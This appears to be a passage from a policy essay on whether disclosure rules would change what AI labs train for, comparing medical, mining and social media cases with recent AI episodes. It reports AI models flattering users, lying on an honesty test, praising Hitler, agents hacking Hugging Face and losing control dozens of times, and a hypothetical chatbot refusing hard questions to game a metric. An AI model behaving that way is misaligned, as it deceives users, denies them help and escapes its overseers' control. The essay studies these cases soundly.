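A surgeon can lower their death rate by operating better or by choosing healthier patients. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 routine operations and two patients die, a rate of 2%. Ten very ill patients then need surgery. Each has a 20% chance of dying during the operation, but a much higher chance of dying without it. If the surgeon operates on all ten, two more deaths would be expected, raising the rate to 3.6%. Risk adjustment is supposed to give credit for difficult cases, but no formula captures everything a surgeon can see at the bedside, and a surgeon who distrusts the formula has a reason to refuse these patients.

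Many surgeons apparently avoided severely ill patients once their results were published. Schneider and Epstein surveyed Pennsylvania doctors for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996). Of the cardiologists, 59% said it had become harder to find surgeons for these patients, and 63% of the surgeons said they were less willing to operate on them. Doctors disliked the reports, so they may have exaggerated. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published reports, with patients elsewhere. Bypass operations shifted toward healthier people. Patients were also better matched with suitable hospitals, but overall spending rose and health worsened, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had done more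 harm than good, at least in the short run.

Patients had little to do with how surgeons reacted to Pennsylvania's guide to bypass surgery, since most patients never saw it. Schneider and Epstein (1998) interviewed bypass patients in the state for *Use of Public Performance Reports* and found that only 12% had known about the guide before their operation. Fewer than 1% both knew their hospital's rating and said it had influenced them much.

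This is a reason for caution about outcome disclosure, even though it looks better than disclosure of intentions in most other respects. A company that has to publish how often its chatbot gives wrong medical answers could lower that rate by making the chatbot refuse difficult questions. People with the hardest questions, who may have nobody else to ask, would lose the most.

Disclosure can also fail when people don't agree on what to count. Fung and colleagues describe state disclosure rules for medical errors that had little effect, partly because telling an error from bad luck takes a long investigation, and often only a few people saw what happened. Flattery by AI models presents the same problem, since reasonable people will disagree about whether "great question" is an error.

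### Mine safety in financial reports

American mines provide unusually direct evidence that *where* a company discloses information can matter, even when the information is already public. The federal mine safety agency had long posted each mine's citations and injuries online. In 2010, a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia, Congress required companies that report to the securities regulator to include their mines' safety citations and deaths in their financial reports too.

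*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. Citations fell by an extra 11% and injuries by an extra 13% at the mines covered by the rule. Productivity there fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the safety improvements slowed work. The comparison is good because inspectors visited both groups and the safety records of both were public. Still, the mine whose explosion prompted the rule belonged to a listed company, and other listed companies may have become more careful for that reason alone. The researchers examined such alternative explanations and found more support for the effect of circulating the records more widely, possibly through pressure from shareholders.

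A mining executive signs the financial report and has to answer investors' questions about it, but nobody has to do that for an entry in a government database. An AI company could post an accurate account of its reward signals on a website and never be asked about it. If the same account were in a stock market filing, the company's directors and lawyers would at least see it.

### What social media companies say about ranking

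Social media companies, unlike the companies in these other industries, more or less have to disclose an aim, so they are the closest parallel to a lab that has to disclose an optimization target. A feed usually estimates how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and shows the posts with the highest totals first. A chatbot's reward adds up weighted signals in much the same way.

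When Twitter, now X, voluntarily published much of its ranking code in spring 2023, the documentation included weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the author responds to, and −369 for reporting the post. With these weights, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.185. An irritating post with a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply would score 0.55 and rank higher.

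The public learned through a leak how Facebook weighted reactions to posts. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article, reported that from 2017 Facebook counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five times a like. Facebook's own researchers later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company cut the weight of the angry face in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. This changed what Facebook optimized for, but it happened a year before the public heard about it, so the change owes more to internal evidence than to disclosure.

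Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain their ranking in their terms and conditions. A platform must describe in plain language the main parameters of its recommender system, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change those parameters. If it offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself. The rule has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024, and violations can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

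A platform can comply with Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act without publishing any of the weights its recommender system gives to different factors. "We prioritize posts that you are likely to find relevant, based on your activity" comes close to satisfying the rule, and it would be true of nearly every feed. The rule also requires platforms to put the explanation in their terms and conditions, which hardly anyone opens.

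There is little good evidence of what Article 27 itself has changed. In August 2023, Meta and TikTok gave European users ways to see content that wasn't selected by profiling them, but Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer such an option. The companies were therefore responding to an order to change the product, not to Article 27's duty to explain it. Even then, Meta made the option hard to keep. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered the company to let Dutch users make a lasting choice of feed on Facebook and Instagram, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed.

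The European Commission has not made ranking explanations its first priority either. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over the company's sale of verification badges, its poor archive of advertisements and the obstacles it created for researchers who wanted data.

An experiment with users shows why platforms might resist disclosure rules. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which was run with Meta and gave a random group of Americans a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram than people who kept the usual feed. A platform could therefore lose a lot of its users' attention if a better explanation of ranking persuaded many of them to switch. The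 chronological feed was not clearly better for users, however. It contained less uncivil language on Facebook but more material from untrustworthy sources, and it did not significantly change people's political attitudes.

Twitter's code release did lead to one quick change. Readers found that the code labeled some posts by whether the author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Engineers said the labels were used only to gather statistics and didn't affect ranking, and the company deleted them from the public code within a few hours. Outsiders could confirm the deletion but not whether anything had changed in the system that ranked their posts. The fifth premise has to rule out this response.

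### What the cases have in common

The table lists the cases with the clearest improvement first. A fact about a product's contents counts as an outcome because it describes what the company made rather than what it intended to make.

| Case | Standard measure? | Outcome or intention? | Cheap to improve? | Checked? | Who acts on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's warning labels | Yes | Outcome | Yes for yogurt, no for cookies | Laboratories can test | Shoppers, food makers | Less sugar and fewer calories |
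| Trans fat labels | Yes | Outcome | Often | Rarely, but laboratories can test | Food makers, shoppers | Large fall, cause partly uncertain |
| Mine safety | Yes | Outcome | At some cost to output | Yes, by inspectors | Probably investors | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Toxic releases | Yes | Outcome, often estimated | Varies | Seldom | Investors, press, companies | Reported fall, true size uncertain |
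| Restaurant grades | Yes | Outcome | Usually | Yes, but unevenly | Diners | Better scores, health effect unproven |
| Sesame labels | Yes | Outcome | Cheaper to add sesame | Through recalls | Allergic shoppers, lawyers | Clearer labels, fewer safe breads |
| Surgeons' death rates | Yes | Outcome | Cheaper to avoid sick patients | Yes, by the state | Surgeons, few patients | Worse care for the sickest |
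| Article 27 | No | Mostly intention | No, costs attention | Hard from outside | Few users | Little evidence of change |

In the cases at the top of the table, unlike the sesame and surgery cases, the easiest way to look better was also a way to be better. Yogurt makers could escape the label only by removing sugar or calories, while a surgeon could improve a death rate by turning a patient away. A standard measure isn't enough, since the rules that backfired had one too. Disclosure also worked better when someone with influence over the company, often an investor or its own managers, cared about the number. The drop in drug companies' spending on doctors in Washington, D.C., may be another example of that influence.

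Independent checking is less consistently associated with success. Trans fat levels fell despite weak enforcement, and the surgery reports did harm even though the state verified them. Checking probably matters most when outsiders can't measure what is being disclosed, as with pollution estimates and especially reward weights.

Eight cases are too few to show which features cause which effects. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations don't appear in the table, and others might judge several of the entries differently. Researchers also tend to study rules that somebody expected to matter. Article 27 is the only case about an intention, but it also lacks a standard measure, a cheap way for companies to improve, an easy way to check what they disclose, and an attentive audience. Any of these five things could explain its poor record so far, and a rule that made platforms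 publish their weights in a common format might do better.

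## How AI labs have responded to disclosure so far

Several AI companies have had to react when the public could read documents describing what the companies wanted their models to do. Some published the documents themselves, one company's rules leaked, and California law has required some disclosures since January 2026. The fifth premise holds only if the companies changed their models or products as well as the documents.

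### Meta's rules on children

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. A spokesman called the passages errors that contradicted company policy and said Meta had removed them. According to Reuters, however, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to release the revised document.

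At that point Meta had changed only a document, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the chatbots behaved differently. Two weeks later Meta said it was training them to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, as well as discussions of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It also limited which of its AI characters teenagers could use, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to all of them while it worked on a new version. Outsiders can check the suspension by opening a teenager's account, so it is better evidence than the claim about training.

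Meta faced pressure from more than the news report. A US senator opened an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies before the end of the month. When Meta suspended teenagers' access, it was about to go to trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms, in a case the state had brought long before the leak. Meta's staff had written the leaked text for colleagues, and a more careful public version might not have alarmed anyone.

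### Grok's system prompts

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts because of an earlier failure. On May 14, 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization. It promised to review changes more strictly and to post the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

In early July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the instruction the same day. Both the instruction and its deletion were publicly visible.

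The published line may not have been the main cause. On July 12 xAI apologized and blamed a software update that gave Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering. Chan describes the July change as unauthorized, but xAI used "unauthorized" for the May incident and presented the July one as its own mistake. On xAI's account, people who blamed the published line apparently hadn't seen all of Grok's instructions.

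That month, users of the newly released Grok 4 also found that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects, although its prompt did not tell it to. xAI explained on July 15 that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and searched for the company's or Musk's views to match them. The company changed the prompt to discourage this and posted the new wording. The behavior probably came from training, so users could not have learned of it from a published prompt.

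Editing a system prompt takes effect without retraining, so a company can't revise its published prompt just for show if that prompt is the one in use. In July 2025, publishing the prompt made xAI's corrections visible, and perhaps faster, but did not prevent either failure.

xAI also made a precise commitment and soon found an exception to it. As Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts, the company published a risk framework in August 2025 that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. Model Republic counters that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own. Because xAI had published a number,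 outsiders could see that it had made an exception, but the number did not stop the release.

### OpenAI's promise about revenue

OpenAI's Model Spec has a section called "No other objectives". According to the company's March 2026 summary, this section commits OpenAI to optimizing responses for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI had announced two months earlier that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT, so keeping the commitment now meant giving up more potential revenue.

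OpenAI seems to have kept its public position after introducing ads. In August 2025, before the ads, the company said it cared less about time spent than about usefulness. By late 2025, the Model Spec also included an instruction that the model not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. When OpenAI announced the ads in January 2026, it promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and said it did not optimize for time spent in the product. The March summary retained the commitment about revenue but qualified the one about time with the word "non-beneficial".

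That word matters because OpenAI decides which time is beneficial. The promise also covers the model's responses, while advertising income depends on how much people use the whole product. Suppose a user has 10 conversations a week and sees an ad in every fifth one, or two ads a week. If a new reminder feature raises that to 12 conversations, the user sees an average of 2.4 ads a week. OpenAI would have 20% more ads to sell without changing the model's responses.

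A closing question, such as an offer to draft the email the user has just described, is harder to classify because it is part of the response and may save the user time, but also keeps the conversation going. To judge whether the offer broke the promise, someone would need to know how OpenAI tested it and which result the company preferred.

OpenAI acknowledges that observers cannot directly measure some of these commitments in the model's behavior, because they concern what the company intends when it trains the model. OpenAI also says it will never use system messages to deliberately make the model less objective in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not cover products other companies build on the same model, such as a shopping assistant.

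In February 2026 Anthropic responded to the ads in a rival's chatbot by announcing that Claude would remain free of advertising, and it ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots with ads. This is roughly how competition over optimization targets should work, with one company adopting a visible policy and another advertising the opposite. But viewers could understand the promise without a model spec, and it was easy for Anthropic to make because the company earned most of its money from businesses and had no advertising income to give up.

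### How Anthropic uses Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023, a list of short principles, some adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The company also explained how it used the list. The model criticized and rewrote its own answers in light of the principles, then judged which of two answers fit them better. Those judgments became a reward signal.

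By late 2025 Anthropic was training Claude on a longer document that it had not published. A user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of the text, and in December Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the output was based on a real document used in training. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. The company had said it planned to release the text, so the extraction may have affected only the timing of its release.

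Anthropic says it uses the new constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses the text to produce training material, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. If Anthropic trains on those rankings as it did in 2023, the constitution would be the source of a reward signal as well as a description of the behavior the company wants. Readers could then learn more about the training objective from it than from a document that only describes the intended result.

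Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not specify how much weight it has in training relative to other rewards, such as those for solving coding problems or pleasing human raters. The constitution instructs Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their reliance on it, but a large enough reward for approval could override those instructions. Anthropic also says that some specialized models fall outside the constitution, so readers need to know which model a product uses to tell whether the constitution applies.

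Publishing the new constitution gave people a better description of Claude, but there is no sign that it changed Claude, since Anthropic was already using such a document in training. Comparing it with the 2023 constitution also shows why it is hard to tell whether a spec has become vaguer. *SpecEval* split the old constitution into separate statements and tested each. The new one has a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains values and relies on Claude's judgment, which is harder to score. Anthropic says it chose this approach because a model that understands the purpose of a rule will handle unfamiliar situations better. That may be right, but a company that wanted to avoid being tested could give the same reason.

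### The first filings under California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires labs to summarize their training data but leaves the level of detail open. The summaries show how labs describe something valuable under such a law, though not how they would describe their optimization targets.

Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's analysis, compares the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI wrote a short account that touches on each of the law's twelve topics, while Anthropic answered them one by one with somewhat more explanation. Both listed broad categories, such as public information, data from business partners, data from users and human evaluators, and synthetic data, without naming any datasets.

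OpenAI stated that its datasets include "data that may be protected by copyright" and data in the public domain, as would the datasets of almost any model trained on text from the internet. Anthropic added that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically. OpenAI did not explain how it collects web pages.

Goodwin found in mid-January that other developers had published little, apparently because many were waiting to see what the largest companies would do. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) predicts that the two filings will become the practical standard, since the law does not define a "high-level summary" and the state had issued no guidance. If regulators accept the first vague filing, a company that files a more detailed one gives information to its competitors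 without gaining anything.

Neither analysis reports that a company changed its training data because of the law. That is not surprising, because a company whose summary mentions only "publicly available information" can add or drop thousands of sources without having to revise the summary.

### OpenAI's safety frameworks under SB 53

SB 53 is a better test because it requires large developers to follow the catastrophic-risk frameworks they publish. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

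The first public dispute came within six weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

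OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it.

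Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI may well have meant all along what it said in February. But if a company can explain an ambiguous rule on the day it releases a product, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is clarifying the rule or making an excuse for breaking it.

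The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no finding on the complaint. The maximum penalty for a violation is only about 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties.

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of the twelve ratings due, four for each release.

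The Midas Project complained again. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini, "Once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it." OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its safety work, and the newer document as an explanation of how that work meets particular regulations.

OpenAI had tested the models under the older framework and published the results, so the missing ratings do not mean that it skipped safety testing altogether. However, the Midas Project says the older framework does not cover loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI's document for regulators contained a specific promise that its everyday process was not set up to fulfill. A company required to publish its optimization targets could likewise give regulators one description and its engineers another.

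The Preparedness Framework may have made OpenAI more careful in August. *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that the company paused work on the unreleased model Astra on August 7 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's top level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI moved Astra into isolated testing and committed to an outside evaluation. It released the model about a month later and rated it at that top level. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's record of the company acting on a published commitment when doing so was to its disadvantage. But the pause came just weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company might have been as careful without any framework.

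### What the law did not bring out

SB 53 did little to inform the public about that break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover it, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, considers this a mistake. According to Fortune (2026), companies generally have 15 days to tell the state about unauthorized access or a loss of control that leads to injuries or damage, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

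In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the rules should go beyond reporting. This was a real change of position, but it followed a serious accident, and large companies can benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that these assurances were misleading because the company did not follow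 its own internal policies.

The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims. If the figure is right, the state learned it by investigating, and a rule covering only incidents with proven damage would have missed many of these.

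### Developers under the EU AI Act

Most of what the EU AI Act requires labs to disclose goes to the AI Office, so the public can see little of how the largest labs have responded. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), the most direct evidence available, looks at a different group of developers. It reports a search of Hugging Face's public pages for models, datasets and small applications, covering material posted up to September 2, 2026, one month after the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers.

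Of more than 4.2 million description pages, 1,394 (about one in 3,000) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Among the 1,012 pages for models, 94% contained a short statement about compliance or who was responsible for it. Some developers declared that they complied, and others said compliance was up to users. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements focus more on who is responsible than on how anyone complies.

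One developer retired the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the Act. Another argued that the Act did not apply to its model because it had used too little computing power, but it had mistaken a figure in nonbinding guidance for a threshold in the law.

Other users provided little oversight. Users alleged violations in 15 discussions, but one user had started ten of them. People reported that user as spam in three cases, and the page's owners hid the discussion in two.

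These figures probably understate compliance. Many of the pages belong to hobbyists with few or no duties under the Act, some developers may meet its requirements without naming it, and companies tend to handle legal matters elsewhere. The study counted only English text. It provides almost no evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose main models are not on the site.

### Scores for transparency

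The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked disclosure by AI companies since 2023. Researchers, mostly at American universities, check which of 100 kinds of information each company publishes about its data, computing power, models and users. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40.

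| Edition | Average | Highest score | Companies | Criteria | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers collected it |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 | 14 | Original 100 | All companies sent reports |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 | 13 | Revised 100 | Seven sent reports, researchers collected the rest |

The averages are not directly comparable. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new criteria for 2025 and made several old ones harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

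Much of the 2024 improvement also came from a change in method. That year the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and companies could earn points for including facts they had never published. In 2025, 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

Still, the new criteria explain only part of the 2025 drop. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. The other two companies, IBM and Writer, probably would not have improved if tougher criteria were the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding facts they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

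Only a few of the index's 100 criteria concern optimization targets. These include whether a company describes the learning objective of each training stage, lists the behavior it permits and prohibits, and publishes its system prompt. A company could therefore gain or lose 30 points by changing what it discloses about energy and data, without revealing any more or less about what its training rewards.

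Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models. The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, about two months after the code's duties began to apply, so the signatories may already have been more open before they signed.

A newer review by the nonprofit Partnership on AI covers 13 developers, several of which are also in the index. According to Smith's summary of the review, *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), a few leading organizations are working out what to share about their models' effects, while the rest are slow to follow. The public now knows more about how people use AI but still does not know how common the harms are.

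### Vaguer documents or a race to the top

Critics of a mandate worry that companies will disclose less once they can be penalized for false statements or broken commitments. Supporters expect each company that publishes to put pressure on the others to do the same.

People who expect vaguer documents can point to the AB 2013 filings and to OpenAI's appeal to ambiguity under SB 53. In January 2026, Anthropic had a training-data summary and a new constitution on its website. It wrote the summary because of a law and named no datasets in it. The constitution, which it published voluntarily, is long, specific in many places and explains its role in training. OpenAI's Model Spec, which has worked examples of good and bad answers, is also far more informative than the company's training-data filing. However, training data is a closely guarded secret and the subject of copyright lawsuits, so both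 companies would probably have said little about it in any document.

California's lawsuit supports the worry about litigation, since the state is using OpenAI's own safety assurances against the company. Other companies' lawyers may now advise them to say that they "aim to" monitor their models, though a company that avoids promises it can't keep is arguably doing what the law intends. But the state sued after a cyberattack that, by its account, lasted two and a half days, and none of the episodes here includes a lawsuit over a model spec alone.

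Supporters of publication have some evidence too. A comment on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that getting OpenAI to confirm a commitment in writing would make it harder for the company to back out and easier to persuade other companies to make the same commitment. OpenAI similarly says that its own staff can't change a published rule without others noticing. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI gave up its copyright in the 2025 version so that anyone could adapt it, and Anthropic did the same with its constitution. OpenAI also announced its embedded assessors a month after Anthropic announced its own arrangement with METR.

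But other companies have often not followed. In 2025, xAI and Anthropic published their system prompts, while three of the largest developers still kept theirs private. In the transparency index, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain nothing from a very high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, and finds little sign of industry-wide incentives.

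Who the customers are may explain some of the difference in scores. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which can ask for documentation before they sign a contract. Companies that sell to consumers have less reason to compete on disclosure because few consumers ask for it. On this evidence, publication has led to some imitation between close rivals, but labs in general have not begun competing to disclose more.

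### Why the record can't settle the fifth premise

In most of these episodes the company had another reason to act. The table separates changes to documents from changes to products or conduct.

| Episode | Change to documents | Change to product or conduct | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's leaked rules | Removed passages | Restricted, then suspended, teenagers' access to AI characters | Investigations, lawsuits |
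| Grok's prompts, July 2025 | Removed or rewrote lines | The same edits changed Grok's instructions | Public outrage at the posts themselves |
| OpenAI's promise about revenue | Kept, with a qualification about time | Introduced ads, effect on training unknown | Need for income |
| Claude's constitution | Published a new version | None known to result from publication | Users had extracted part of the text |
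| AB 2013 filings | Added general summaries | None known | |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Clarified one, added another | Paused Astra for about a month | The Hugging Face break-in |

No comparison group shows what the same company would have done without disclosure. Meta might have restricted its characters because of the New Mexico case alone. The mine safety researchers had a comparison group, but one would be hard to find for AI because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and nearly all of them fall under the same laws.

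The sample is also skewed toward failures. Reuters wrote about Meta's rules because they were shocking, and the Midas Project reports on companies it thinks broke their commitments. If a lawyer read a draft spec before publication and persuaded engineers to drop an objectionable target, disclosure would have worked, but outsiders would never know about the change.

Much of the disclosure so far has been voluntary, so it may be a poor guide to how labs would respond to a mandate. Companies could choose what to publish and when, and those with the most to hide could publish nothing. Mandatory disclosure is less than a year old and covers training data and catastrophic risk. No lab has yet had to tell the public what its training process rewards, so the closest evidence on the fifth premise still comes from disclosure rules on other subjects.

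## What an AI disclosure rule would need in order to work

Laws on AI training data can fail in three ways, which Shen and colleagues call gaps. A law has a specification gap when it requires less information than its goal calls for, and an enforcement gap when nobody makes companies disclose or checks that their disclosures are true. It has an impact gap when accurate disclosures change neither what developers do nor what the public understands.

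California's AB 2013 faces three problems. It requires developers to say whether their training data include personal information, but people who want to know whether a company used their data would have to search the dataset, and no current law gives them that access. Amendments further limited what developers must disclose by replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". The law also doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency. Finally, even a well-informed customer may have no better option, because most companies train on as much of the internet as they can get.

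Eight requirements would help a rule on optimization targets avoid these gaps.

| Requirement | What has gone wrong without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the behavior to change and the audience | AB 2013 pursues privacy, copyright and data quality through one vague summary | Specification |
| List reward signals and approximate weights, or explain why not | "We use user feedback" can describe chatbots that behave in opposite ways | Specification |
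| Report measured behavior beside each target | OpenAI's Model Spec opposed flattery while GPT-4o flattered people | Specification |
| Use a common format | Platforms explain their ranking under Article 27 in terms too general to compare | Impact |
| Give regulators and auditors the detail, and the public a short version | Almost nobody opens long documents, and companies leave secrets out of public ones | Enforcement and impact |
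| Cover incentives that a lab can remove | Advisers who could not refuse a conflict gave worse advice after disclosing it | Impact |
| Require dated notice of changes | OpenAI did not announce its new thumbs-up signal before the rollout | Enforcement |
| Fund an enforcer and set penalties above the gain from vagueness | The FDA stopped checking random samples of nutrition labels | Enforcement |

### One behavior and one audience

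If a law's only stated purpose is transparency, nobody can tell whether it has worked. A narrower purpose might be to make chatbots endorse fewer bad decisions about health, money and work. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues suggest designing disclosures around people's decisions, such as whether to buy an AI system or follow its advice. One document is unlikely to work well for both a buyer, who needs to compare products, and someone reading an answer, who needs a short warning in the chat window.

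The rule also has to define the behavior. For example, it could count an answer as sycophantic if the chatbot endorses a user's plan but rejects the same plan when the user attributes it to someone else. Loose definitions make it easy to leave things out of a disclosure. When American federal agencies had to list their uses of AI, Customs and Border Protection did not count its facial scanning as AI.

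A narrow rule could soon be out of date, because labs might reduce flattery while some other problem grew. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that updating a federal law can take years, and wants an agency to have the power to change what developers must report. In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and coauthors write that governments may lock in policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Starting with one behavior and letting an agency add others would be a reasonable compromise.

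The report also predicts that California's early choices about SB 53, including which companies to cover and how much detail to require, will shape its approach for years. If California accepts vague filings in the first year, it may find it hard to ask for more detail in the third.

### Reward weights on a common scale

Since a reward weight means little without the scale of the scores, a rule should ask how much each signal contributes to the differences between answers:

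share of signal i = wᵢsᵢ / (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ)

Here w is a signal's weight and s is the standard deviation of its scores, which measures how much they vary among answers to the same prompt. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while approval has a weight of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 2. Accuracy contributes 0.095 and approval 0.1, so approval's share is about 51%. The company could still truthfully report approval's weight as 5%.

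The shares are approximate, partly because users often approve of accurate answers too. Publishing them in bands, such as 10–20%, would avoid false precision and reveal less to competitors.

Companies would still object that the bands give away trade secrets. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that labs can manage such concerns, noting that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, data and training in 2020. It also argues that rivals probably already understand technical measures common across the industry. This second argument is weaker when applied to reward weights, because each company chooses its own.

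Some labs may be unable to give a single set of weights because they train in several stages and grade different tasks differently. Guha and colleagues warn against requiring information that developers can't produce, so the rule should let a lab explain an omission but require a substitute. For example, the lab could run its graders on 500 standard pairs of answers and report how often they score the more agreeable answer above the more accurate one. Without this requirement, labs would probably routinely say that their training is too complex to summarize.

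### A measurement for every target

Guha and colleagues expect buyers to learn more from measured performance than from how a developer built a system. Meta trained its Galactica model on carefully selected scientific texts, but the model still produced false scientific claims, much as models trained on unfiltered web pages do. A rule should therefore require developers to put a test result, or the words "not tested", beside each behavioral target.

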